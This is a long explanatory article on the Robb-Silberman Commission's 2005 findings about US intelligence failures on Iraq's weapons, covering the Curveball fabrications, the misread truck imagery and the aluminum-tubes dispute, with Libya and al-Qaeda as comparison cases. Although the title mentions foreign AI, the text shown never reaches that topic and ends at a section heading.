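# The Robb-Silberman Commission on US science and technology intelligence, and what its findings mean for assessing foreign AI

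## The 2005 commission and how US intelligence judges foreign weapons programs

The Robb-Silberman Commission was a nine-member panel that President George W. Bush appointed in February 2004 to explain why US intelligence agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons and to recommend improvements. It was named after its co-chairmen, former senator Charles Robb and federal appeals judge Laurence Silberman, and its much longer formal name referred to US intelligence capabilities regarding weapons of mass destruction. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, and that the same flaws were still common in work on other countries.

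Much of the commission's review concerned science and technology intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about foreign research, engineering and weapons programs. An analyst might have to work out from a purchase order, a satellite photograph and a defector's story whether a plant makes pesticide or nerve agent, while the government that owns the plant tries to hide the answer. Usually nobody outside that government learns whether the analyst was right. Iraq was an exception because investigators could inspect the country after the 2003 invasion.

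### How an estimate is made

In 2005 the US Intelligence Community consisted of 15 organizations. Officials state what they need to know, collectors gather information, analysts interpret it, and readers of the finished reports ask new questions, which restart the cycle. Collectors use people with access to secrets, intercepted communications, overhead images, measurements of physical traces such as the tremor from a nuclear explosion, and publicly available material. This information is often incomplete or contradictory, and foreign governments plant some of it, so analysts have to fill the gaps with experience and judgment.

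A few of the 15 matter for the weapons cases. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources and employs analysts who use every kind of information. Its weapons specialists worked in the Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation, and Arms Control Center (WINPAC). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, also has both collectors and analysts. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center has the government's recognized experts on conventional military equipment such as rockets. The Energy Department has an intelligence office that studies foreign nuclear weapons, and it owns the laboratories that design American ones.

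A December 2004 law put a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) at the head of the US Intelligence Community. Previously, one person had both run the CIA and led the whole community. Congress split the two jobs about halfway through the commission's inquiry, and the commissioners thought the new office had broad responsibilities but only ambiguous powers to meet them.

A National Intelligence Estimate is the Intelligence Community's most authoritative written judgment, which the agencies use to speak jointly on an important question. Senior policymakers can request one, as can the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the writing. The process starts with terms of reference that fix the exact question. A council officer who specializes in the subject then supervises a draft and circulates it to the agencies. Each agency appoints a senior representative to argue its position at coordination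 meetings, and an agency that cannot accept a judgment may write a dissent into the document. Outside readers review the result, the council's managers approve it, and a senior board under the CIA director signs it off. Review and coordination take at least a month, and the whole process normally takes several months.

The procedure counts every agency equally, which was a serious weakness on technical questions. One senior intelligence official told the commission that the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE", even on a subject where one of them plainly knows more. The usual wording, "most agencies believe", can hide that the dissenter is the expert. It can also hide disagreement among those who agree on the conclusion. In 2002 the CIA and the Energy Department both concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but the CIA relied on a purchase of aluminum tubes that the Energy Department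 did not think was related to the program.

### The Estimate of October 2002

Senator Richard Durbin requested the Estimate on Iraq, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, on September 9, 2002 and wanted it within three weeks, so the agencies held one long coordination session instead of the several they might normally have held. They could have started in July, when the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested an Estimate on covert action that was also to cover Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional office never passed that request to the officers responsible for weapons. The commissioners called the rush unfortunate but did not think it had substantially changed the conclusions, since the agencies had made most of the basic errors well before the October 2002 Estimate.

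The document ran to 90 pages, almost twice the average, which encouraged busy readers to stop at the summary. Those who did missed the admission on page 13 that the agencies knew less about Iraq's current nuclear program than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. By that point the drafters had twice asserted that Iraq was rebuilding the program. Staff were also trying to reconcile the summary with a public paper on the same subject, which the White House had requested in May, and they dropped caveats such as "we assess" in the process.

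Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, describe the Estimate as an important part of the basis for Congress's October 2002 vote to authorize force. The invasion followed in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, then searched the country and compiled its own account of what Iraq had been doing.

| Subject | The agencies' judgment, October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
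|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its weapons program and, if left alone, would probably have a weapon within the decade, though probably not before 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild the ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991 |
| Biological | A larger and more advanced capability than before the Gulf War, with mobile production plants | No stockpiles of agent and no mobile plants |
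| Chemical | Renewed production of mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, GF and VX, with a stockpile of 100 to 500 metric tons | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production after 1991 |
| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents | Not meant for biological agents |
| Ballistic missiles | Ranges beyond the 150 kilometers that the United Nations allowed | Correct for some of the missiles |

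The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, Carl Ford, who headed the bureau at the time, told senior officials before the war that Iraq might not have restarted its nuclear program.

### Where the commission came from

In January 2004 David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, told Congress that his team had found no weapons stockpiles. The public wanted to know whether the intelligence agencies had blundered or the government had misled the country. Bush created the commission by signing Executive Order 13328 on February 6, 2004. Colby and Baker write that he hoped to head off an inquiry by a panel appointed by Congress. Both worked on the commission's staff, Baker as general counsel, so they are well informed but not entirely neutral.

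The order let the president choose up to nine members, set a deadline of March 31, 2005, and gave the commission access to any relevant information in the executive branch, to the extent that the law allowed. It did not grant subpoena power. Some critics had wanted Congress to create the panel and grant that power, as it had for the commission on the September 11 attacks. To make up for this, Silberman promised the other members that he would resign if the government refused any request for information. When officials hesitated to show the commission the President's Daily Brief, the short collection of intelligence articles that the president receives each morning, Silberman threatened to leave, and the White House then let a small group of commissioners read a selection on Iraq.

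The members came from both parties. Senator John McCain had called for an independent inquiry the month before. Patricia Wald was a retired appeals judge. Walter Slocombe had been the Pentagon's policy chief, Henry Rowen had chaired the National Intelligence Council, and William Studeman, a retired admiral, had directed the National Security Agency and served as deputy head of the CIA. Richard Levin was president of Yale. Charles Vest, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until later in 2004, was the closest the panel had to a scientist. Most of the staff were current or former intelligence professionals, and they worked in earnest from late summer 2004. After delivering its report, the commission closed its office on May 27, 2005, according to its *About the Commission* page.

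### What the commissioners concluded

The president had named three cases for the commission to study: Iraq, Libya, and Afghanistan under the Taliban, where the question was what al-Qaeda had been working on. In each case, people could later compare the intelligence with the facts. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and al-Qaeda left documents behind.

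Libya counted as a success. The agencies had correctly judged that it was trying to enrich uranium and that it held chemical weapons, although they overestimated the size of the chemical stockpile and how well Libya could use its nuclear equipment. In Afghanistan they underestimated how far al-Qaeda's work on biological weapons had advanced. They had also underestimated Iraq in November 1990, when analysts expected it to have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a much broader program than they had imagined. The agencies therefore did not consistently exaggerate, and analysts' embarrassment over the 1990 estimate helps explain their alarm about Iraq in 2002.

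On Iraq, the commission blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to tell readers how much of the case was assumption. It found that analysts had come to treat a reasonable hypothesis as a presumption, then accepted weak evidence for it and explained away evidence against it. It did not blame them for suspecting Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons before and had obstructed inspectors for years, or expect anyone to have uncovered decisions that only a handful of his closest advisers knew about. The commission wrote that an Estimate that had openly argued from Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong, but much easier to defend.

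This is a sensible way to judge people who work with fragmentary evidence, but agencies that had met the standard perfectly would probably still have told the president that Iraq had banned weapons. The commissioners conceded that more attention to Iraq's politics, including the possibility that Saddam had disarmed, would probably not have changed the agencies' judgments. Better practice would have lowered readers' confidence in those judgments, but no one knows whether that would have changed any decision.

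The commissioners also reviewed US intelligence on terrorism, Iran, North Korea, China and Russia. They reported that the agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the nuclear programs of many of the most dangerous states and groups, and in some cases less than five or ten years earlier.

### The limits of the inquiry

Bush's order did not authorize the commission to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence they received. The commissioners interviewed many officials, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. Many critics thought this left out the main question. The president and other officials had made definite public statements about Iraqi weapons, and the Estimate, though flawed, contained many qualifications that those statements lacked.

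Ellen Laipson, vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, made the most careful version of the objection in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*. She argued that intelligence has a supply side and a demand side, and that an inquiry into only one of them cannot fully explain a failure. The commission had asked analysts whether they altered their conclusions under political pressure, all of them said no, and it found that pressure had not changed any analyst's judgment. Laipson thought the question was too narrow for people who worked every day with a confident administration that did not hide its disdain for views unlike its own.

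The evidence supports the commission's narrow finding that nobody changed a judgment under political pressure. The CIA's ombudsman found the same in a separate inquiry that included confidential interviews. But the commission's own material gives considerable support to Laipson's broader point. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. WINPAC analysts described managers who rewarded agreement with the consensus. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic directorate. The commission's interpretation of these figures, that conformity was not peculiar to Iraq, is fair but not reassuring.

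Laipson also complained that the commission said little about how much US agencies depended on United Nations inspectors, which the agencies found hard to admit. By the later 1990s, Laipson argued, the inspectors knew more about Iraq's weapons than any single government did and had begun to doubt that large stockpiles remained.

Even so, Laipson rated the report the best of the inquiries into intelligence failure, for its insight into how analysts work and how large bureaucracies behave, and for its modest claims about what reform could achieve. The report is stronger on explanation than on new facts. The Arms Control Association's news account found that it added little on Iraq to what the Senate Intelligence Committee and the Iraq Survey Group had already published, apart from a long discussion of the unreliable defector behind the biological weapons claims.

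Secrecy also limits the report. The public version omits two chapters of the 692-page classified version, one on covert action and one on Iran and North Korea. The commissioners explained that even general statements about how well the agencies understood those two countries were secret. Readers can therefore check the account of Iraq in great detail, but they must largely trust the claim that the flaws it describes also affected work on current targets. That claim is the main reason to treat Iraq as more than one bad case.

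Only about two of the report's roughly 600 pages deal with science and technology analysis as a subject in its own right, and they rely heavily on a study by another panel, the Intelligence Science Board. Most of what the commissioners learned about technical judgment is in the 200 or so pages on Iraq, where they followed particular sources, photographs and pieces of metal from collection to the sentences based on them in the Estimate.

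## Collecting evidence on a hidden technical program

US agencies learned very little about Iraq's weapons programs from human sources, intercepted messages, satellite images or physical measurements. The *List of Findings and Recommendations*, an appendix to the Robb-Silberman Commission's report, contains 27 general conclusions about Iraq. The first 11 concern collection, and none of them is favorable.

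Iraq was a difficult place to collect intelligence. United Nations inspectors left in 1998, the United States had no embassy there, and Iraq's security services made it extremely hard to recruit officials as sources. One senior policymaker told the commission that after 1998 the Intelligence Community "was running on fumes".

### What the agencies could collect in Iraq

After 1998 the CIA had no source of its own in Iraq dedicated to reporting on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and in 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi sources on any subject. It relied on defectors and on allied intelligence services, whose informants it often could not question or even identify. The commission blamed some of this on the CIA and the DIA rewarding their officers largely for the number of people they recruited. That favored recruits who were easy to reach and knew few secrets, and it discouraged officers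 from taking time to study languages or weapons technology. Better incentives might not have helped much in this case, because Saddam was so secretive that the commissioners doubted whether even a source at the top of the government could have explained his decisions.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, could not access the Iraqi messages most likely to concern weapons. The obstacles were largely technical, but the agency also missed an opportunity. In June 2000 the Collection Concepts Development Center, an office that worked on especially hard intelligence targets, recommended that the NSA check whether Iraq was using a particular channel for weapons business. The NSA did not pursue the recommendation vigorously. By its own account, it discovered only in late 2002 that the Iraqis had this channel, and by then its staff were busy with other work.

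Intercepts did reveal some purchases, and in the late 1990s the agencies concentrated on the networks that bought goods for Iraq. Most of the goods were dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so a purchase rarely showed what the buyer intended. The October 2002 Estimate treated Iraq's expansion of chlorine production as suspicious, on the grounds that permitted imports already met civilian needs. The Iraq Survey Group later found a nationwide shortage of chlorine and plants with corroded equipment. An Iraqi purchasing agent also tried to buy software with maps of the United States for Iraq's drones, and analysts took this as a strong sign that Iraq was considering attacks there. Iraqi officials later explained that the software came in a package with the autopilots they wanted.

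Satellite photographs were good for following troops and construction but poor for finding chemical and biological weapons, because the plants that make these weapons look much like civilian ones. Imagery analysts therefore looked for indirect signs, such as unusual guards or a particular kind of vehicle. Such signs can have innocent explanations, and a government that knows when satellites pass overhead can hide or stage them.

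Measurements of physical traces produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraq's weapons between June 2000 and January 2003, but none gave a definite indication of weapons activity. Collectors needed other sources to know where to measure, and analysts knew too little about the method to trust it. The commissioners also suspected that analysts gave these reports little weight because they did not fit the prevailing view.

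Iraq was skilled at denial (preventing collection) and deception (supplying false information). By the early 1990s the agencies knew that it was trying to flood them with misleading reports, and their wariness turned out to be harmful. Before the war, several human sources told collectors that Iraq had no banned weapons, and officers dismissed them as part of the deception. One source explained that Iraq would never admit to having none because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. The commission thought this source might have come closer to the truth than any other.

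The same reasoning led CIA officials to treat failed searches as evidence that Iraq had mobile biological plants. In September 2001 they wrote to the secretary of defense that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the United Nations inspection body, "indicate they are well hidden". But a failed search cannot make it more likely that the plants exist. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the plants exist, and that a search would miss existing plants four times out of five. After one failed search, the probability that they exist falls to about 44 percent. After five independent failures it is about 25 percent. If Iraq hides things better, the probability falls more slowly, but it never rises. An analyst could have noticed the mistake by asking what search result would have counted as evidence against the plants' existence.

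### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence began passing on his statements in early 2000, although the commissioners did not name Germany in public. By September 2001 the DIA's human intelligence service had distributed 95 reports from him. He said that Iraq had put the plants on trucks, that one had been producing agent since 1997, and that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers.

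The agencies became more certain as his reports accumulated. In December 2000 they still cautioned that the information came from a single source and that they could not confirm Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts in WINPAC were writing that Iraq continued to produce at least three agents. The October 2002 Estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

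Nobody in the US government had established who Curveball was. The German service refused to let Americans question him, saying that he disliked Americans. DIA officials told the commission that their service was only a "conduit" for his reports and that analysts had to decide whether to believe them. The analysts could judge only the content of the reports. His descriptions were detailed, and American contractors confirmed that the design would work. His story also made sense, because Iraq's old program at fixed sites had come to light in 1995, when he said the move to trucks began. But a trained chemical engineer could describe a workable plant without having seen one, so none of this showed that he was a real witness.

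The Estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources", but apart from Curveball these were three people with one report each. One was another asylum seeker, who withdrew his claim in October 2003. The second was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought to the DIA. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, and analysts were using his claim again by July. The Estimate's drafters took the claim from a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. The third had reported production units on trucks and railway cars, and the CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of that information.

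Signs of trouble with Curveball appeared early. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working with the CIA met him for a medical check and noticed that he was hungover and spoke excellent English, though his handlers had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control". In April 2002 another allied service, which still believed much of his account, told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

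The more important evidence against Curveball's account was a wall at the site where he placed the trucks. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed the wall blocking the path he said the trucks used. Analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to fool satellites. They had some reason to think so, because information from 1998 indicated that Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of it. United Nations inspectors visited on February 9, 2003 and found that the wall was permanent. The photographs had offered the best chance to catch the error without visiting the site, because they contradicted a specific claim, but the analysts reinterpreted them and continued to rely on Curveball.

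In autumn 2002 a representative of the German service warned a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. CIA staff debated his reliability at a meeting on December 19. An officer from the division that dealt with the Germans argued that the supposed confirmation of his reports showed only that he had been to certain places, and that he could have learned some of the rest from published material. She noted that his reports had improved over time and tailed off once he had the right to stay in Germany. A WINPAC analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The aide who had called the meeting trusted the analyst, and his written summary played down the doubts.

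Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on February 5, 2003 without hearing of these doubts. He also used a claim from the defector whom the DIA had declared a fabricator. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice attended the preparatory meetings but did not realize that the claim came from the same man. The division chief said he had warned CIA director George Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, about Curveball before the speech, but neither remembered a warning. The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but not that he had heard the full case.

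After the invasion, CIA investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995 and that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and in May the agency formally declared his reports fabricated. In 2011 he publicly admitted inventing the story and said he had wanted to bring down the regime.

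Before the war, an analyst in Washington had no access to the source's former colleagues and probably could not have proved that he was lying. But the analyst could have set the source's reports aside and looked at what remained. The aide who had called the December meeting told the commission that this left one other human source "but not much more". The agencies would then have returned to roughly their 1999 position, when they thought that Iraq was probably working on biological weapons and could resume production quickly. That judgment was also wrong, but readers would have recognized it as a suspicion. The commissioners thought that even a source with a clean record would not have been enough to support the agencies' broad prewar conclusion if no American had ever questioned him.

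### The trucks at the ammunition depots

For most of 2002 the agencies thought Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agent and had not resumed large-scale production. The October Estimate raised the range to 100 to 500 tons and added that Iraq had made much of it in the past year. The new evidence was satellite photographs, taken from March 2002 onward, of trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots at about 11 sites.

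Some of the vehicles were "Samarra-type" trucks, modified Mitsubishi water tankers. In the 1980s such trucks had escorted chemical weapons from Iraq's main plant at Samarra, and inspectors confirmed in 1991 that Iraq had used them for decontamination. Analysts therefore took the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons. The large number of trucks suggested to them that chemical weapons had already reached the army's supply system, which in turn suggested recent production. Every step depended on identifying the trucks correctly. The commission called this layering, meaning that analysts built each assessment on the one before without carrying forward its uncertainty.

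Increased satellite coverage may also explain the apparent rise in traffic. The June 2000 study that made the recommendation to the NSA also advised moving satellite coverage from the no-fly zones, where US aircraft were patrolling, to suspected weapons sites, and the agencies did so. Imagery collection on Iraq's weapons more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and it expanded over Baghdad and suspected sites in March 2002, the month analysts began to see the new activity. Many of them did not know that coverage had changed.

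Suppose, for example, that a tanker truck is visible at a depot in one image out of ten. Ten images will show it about once and 40 images about four times, so an analyst who counts sightings will report a fourfold increase although nothing at the depot has changed. More images also make more places look active. Ten images would miss the truck about 35 percent of the time, and 40 images would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. Across 11 such depots, about seven would have at least one sighting with ten images each, and nearly all would with 40.

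Dividing the sightings by the number of images solves this problem and gives one in ten in both periods, but only the collectors knew how many images there were. Analysts could also have compared only the sites that satellites had photographed regularly before March 2002. This would have excluded the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the most important pieces of evidence and a subject of Powell's speech. Satellites had not photographed it regularly before then because nobody had connected it with chemical or biological weapons.

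WINPAC analysts objected in March 2005 that the truck traffic had fallen in late 2002 while satellites were still taking many photographs, so the frequency of imaging could not explain everything. The objection is reasonable, but the commission claimed only that more frequent imaging might explain part of the increase. Even a real increase would not have shown what the trucks carried. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib using inspections and interviews with its former commanders, and concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and supply work. The Iraq Survey Group investigated the 11 sites, inspected two in depth, and found no chemical munitions at either.

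The misidentification was harder to notice than the counting error, but there were clues. Inspectors had never established that Iraq used all of these tankers for decontamination, and a depot full of explosives obviously needs water and firefighting equipment. The analysts knew the trucks had accompanied chemical weapons, but they also needed to know how often the trucks appeared at depots without such weapons. The commission found no sign that they had seriously considered the harmless explanation.

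The reports from human sources that supported the photographs were poor. The agencies rated none of them highly reliable and only six moderately reliable. One defector said that Iraq had built a single weapon combining nuclear, biological and chemical effects. Analysts recognized this as absurd but accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilize the nerve agent VX. Another source reported that a castor oil factory could be used to make sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, and analysts dealt with the mistake by assuming that the factory could make both. A third source reported on chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs at once, which was implausible in a government that kept each program separate. Analysts missed this because each saw only the reports on their own subject.

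The chemical judgment also depended partly on the biological one. A senior analyst told the commission that the chemical specialists had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a program, until Curveball's reports "pushed" them the other way. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the Estimate would have seen two high-confidence judgments that seemed to reinforce each other, although one fabricator had influenced both.

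### Libya and al-Qaeda

US intelligence did much better on Libya's nuclear program because it penetrated the network that supplied it. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the network, which sold uranium enrichment equipment, weapons information and introductions to other suppliers. By 2000 the agencies had learned that the network was sending Libya centrifuge technology, which separates the form of uranium needed for a bomb, and they later learned that it had also supplied a weapon design. They tracked the ship *BBC China* as it carried centrifuge equipment to Libya, and the seizure gave them definitive proof of a secret enrichment program. The commission considered this a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its weapons programs to inspection. How the agencies penetrated the network remains secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the success came from method and how much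 from luck.

The evidence on Libya was less ambiguous than the evidence on Iraq. Chlorine has many innocent uses, but a complete set of centrifuge technology from a dealer in nuclear equipment has few. The agencies could also check what they heard by finding the ship and inspecting its cargo. The suppliers' presence in several countries probably helped too, because they were easier to reach there than officials in Tripoli.

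The results on Libya's other weapons support this explanation, since they involve the same country and the same agencies. Technical collection contributed little on chemical and biological work, where the necessary goods and knowledge were mostly dual-use. Analysts thought Libya had produced up to about 100 metric tons of mustard agent, but Libya declared about 24. They also believed it had at least a small biological weapons research effort. Inspectors could neither confirm nor rule this out, because all the suspect facilities they visited had legitimate civilian uses.

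Libya did have a nuclear weapons program, so it is an easier test than it looks, because analysts could have been right about that simply by assuming the worst. But before 1999 they regarded Libya as too inept to build advanced weapons, and they changed their minds when new information arrived. They also took seriously the possibility that Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, might give up his programs, and in 2003 they asked a CIA team that tests alternative hypotheses to examine it, though nobody had done the equivalent for Saddam Hussein.

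In Afghanistan the agencies had no comparable access and erred in the other direction. Before the US invasion in October 2001, they judged that al-Qaeda had probably acquired a small quantity of a dangerous biological agent, which the public report calls only "Agent X". They knew of a laboratory the group might use but had no evidence it was doing so. Documents and prisoners later revealed an extensive, well-organized program that had operated for two years before the September 11 attacks. It had several sites, two of them with commercial equipment and specially trained staff. Some questions remained open, including whether the group had isolated cultures of the agent. One counterterrorism official told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the program's size and might still not have understood it without a few papers found in Afghanistan.

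No American source had penetrated al-Qaeda, and satellites and intercepts are poorly suited to finding a small laboratory. Analysts could have recognized that they would see almost nothing whether or not a program existed, so the lack of evidence meant little. Some specialists in state weapons programs instead thought that Afghanistan was too poor and badly equipped for sophisticated work, and that their colleagues who studied terrorism were exaggerating the threat. The two groups seldom worked together to test this assumption. The agencies correctly judged that Osama bin Laden had no nuclear device, but the commission found that they had done so without any hard data.

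## Judging technical evidence: the Iraqi aluminum tubes

The agencies had almost nothing to examine in Afghanistan, but they had samples and exact measurements of Iraq's aluminum tubes, and laboratories that could test them. Most agencies still reached the wrong conclusion about the tubes, which were the main basis for the October 2002 judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

*Technical Difficulties* (Levi 2004) observed that by July 2004 critics of the prewar intelligence had settled on two complaints: that the CIA had turned suspicions into definite conclusions, and that the Bush administration had exaggerated what the agencies told it. The tubes dispute involved a more basic failure, since the commission thought the central question was technical and its answer "known or knowable" at the time.

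### What Iraq tried to buy

In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, an unusually hard and strong aluminum alloy. The tubes were to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Iraq wanted them anodized (given an oxide coating that resists corrosion), wrapped in wax paper and kept apart during shipping. Some of its inquiries were for more than 100,000 tubes. By April 2002 it was also asking for a very precise outer diameter, between 80.9 and 81 mm.

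United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing tubes of this alloy wider than 75 mm, because a buyer could use them to enrich uranium. So Iraq had to hide the purchase whatever the tubes were for, and it worked through front companies and other countries. It also used front companies to buy everyday goods that it could have bought legally. In June 2001 foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000 tubes, and the United States obtained samples.

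### What a centrifuge and a rocket require

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed inside a cylinder called a rotor. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the center richer in uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. A single centrifuge achieves little enrichment, so engineers link thousands of them.

An aluminum rotor as wide as these tubes has to turn about 90,000 times a minute, so its surface moves at roughly 380 meters per second. The stress depends on that speed and on the density of the metal. Wall thickness hardly affects it, because a thicker wall adds as much load as strength. But a thicker wall makes the rotor heavier and harder to balance and support, so designers keep the walls of aluminum rotors to about 1 mm.

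The body of an artillery rocket has to contain burning propellant at high pressure, so a thick wall helps. At the same pressure, a 3.3 mm wall bears less than a third of the stress that a 1 mm wall would. The body must also resist corrosion in storage and be uniform enough for rockets fired together to land near each other.

The CIA compared the tubes with two early centrifuge designs. Jesse Beams developed one in the United States during the Second World War, and the engineer Gernot Zippe described the other in a published report on his laboratory machines. Iraq had built a rotor similar to Beams's in the late 1980s.

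| Tube | Length | Inside diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy in 2001 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Zippe's rotor (closest version) | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 1 mm | Different aluminum alloy |
| Beams's rotor | About 900 mm | 69.9 mm | 3.2 mm | Duralumin, an aluminum alloy |
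| Iraq's own early rotor | 651 mm | 84 mm | 6 mm | Duralumin |

Iraq's best machine before the Gulf War was quite different. German engineers had helped build it, and its carbon-fiber rotor was about 145 mm across.

### How the agencies divided

On April 10, 2001, the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The judgment came largely from one centrifuge analyst in WINPAC, the agency's weapons center. The Energy Department answered the next day that the tubes could serve as rotors but were more likely meant for something else. They were only half as wide as the rotor Iraq had tested in 1990. Iraq's agents were also collecting quotes from several suppliers and haggling over the price, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. But the department admitted that it knew of no Iraqi weapon that matched the tubes.

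On May 9 the Department of Energy reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programs, had seen such tubes at the Nasser metalworks in Baghdad. Iraq used them there to make the Nasser 81, an 81 mm rocket copied from the Italian air-launched Medusa. Iraq had 160,000 of the tubes in 1989 and still had 66,737 in 1996. In a paper now declassified, the department cited this declared stockpile and called conventional military uses more plausible than centrifuges.

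The CIA did not change its position. In July 2001 it wrote that the specifications far exceeded those of any known conventional weapon, including 81 mm rockets. Over the next year it issued at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding to its argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read or criticize them. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found the CIA's presentation "very compelling". In its own paper, the DIA said the tubes might be rocket cases or launch tubes but considered the specifications consistent with Iraq's earlier rotor designs (Defense Intelligence Agency, 2001).

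The CIA's best argument was that Iraq would build what it could, even if the result was poor. Before 1991 Iraq had enriched uranium with large electromagnets, an outdated method, and the agencies had missed much of that program. Old-fashioned aluminum rotors were also the only kind Iraq had made without extensive foreign help. Iraq might therefore have wanted the tubes for rotors even if they would make bad ones, and the commission accepted that their suitability for centrifuges was harder to settle than their suitability for rockets.

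The Energy Department replied that Iraq already had complete drawings of a much better machine and would probably return to it. Nobody had run Beams's design beyond a pilot plant. The tubes were close to Zippe's rotor in inside diameter and to Beams's in length and wall thickness, but they matched neither design. At a meeting to coordinate the Estimate on September 25, 2002, Energy Department analysts asked which design the CIA thought Iraq would use. The WINPAC analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

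The CIA explained the tubes' match with the rocket by saying that the rocket was a cover story. A government hiding a centrifuge program might well order tubes of a size it could explain. But if Iraq would have ordered tubes of this size in either case, the match is no evidence for centrifuges, and the CIA needed other evidence. A plant with 32,000 rotors would need 64,000 end caps and as many bearings, and the Senate Intelligence Committee received no reports that Iraq was looking for them. Iraq already owned tens of thousands of identical tubes, though many had corroded. Iraq was also forbidden to import such tubes for any purpose, so a cover story would have been of little use.

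### The tests

WINPAC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories, to test the tubes. Oak Ridge found that they could be used to enrich uranium, but would do it poorly. Iraq's prewar carbon-fiber centrifuge had four to five times the capacity of one with rotors made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the lower-capacity centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and the Energy Department said that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run that many. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The CIA attributed the surplus to Iraq's habit of ordering far too much in case of defects.

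A CIA contractor then tested whether the tubes were strong enough. It spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the Estimate cited the result as a rough sign that the tubes were suitable, while noting that tests at higher speeds were still to come. In January 2003 the CIA reported that a tube had run at 90,000 revolutions per minute for two hours. In May it corrected the time to 65 minutes and reported that this was the only one of 31 tests in which a tube reached that speed with no apparent deformation. In three other tests the tubes ran faster but deformed.

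The Energy Department concluded that the tubes were too weak. It wanted them to withstand speeds about 20 percent above the operating speed, which meant about 44 percent more stress than in normal use, because stress rises with the square of speed. The tubes that the contractor tested to failure broke at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute, when the stress was only about 14 to 24 percent above normal. A rotor in an enrichment plant also has to run continuously for years, and a test of about an hour is weak evidence that a tube could do that.

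The CIA did not ask the Energy Department to help design these tests. The WINPAC analyst later told Senate investigators, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." Another group of CIA contractors reviewed the intelligence on the tubes in September 2002. They received documents on the 16th and delivered a report on the 17th. They did not consult the Energy Department about the data, and they concluded that the tubes suited a centrifuge and seemed wrong for a rocket.

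In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa rocket, since the Iraqi rocket was a copy of it. The agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The WINPAC analyst said he had twice tried to get the information from the foreign government concerned. Neither the CIA nor the DIA had the specifications until well after the invasion.

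### The Army's rocket experts

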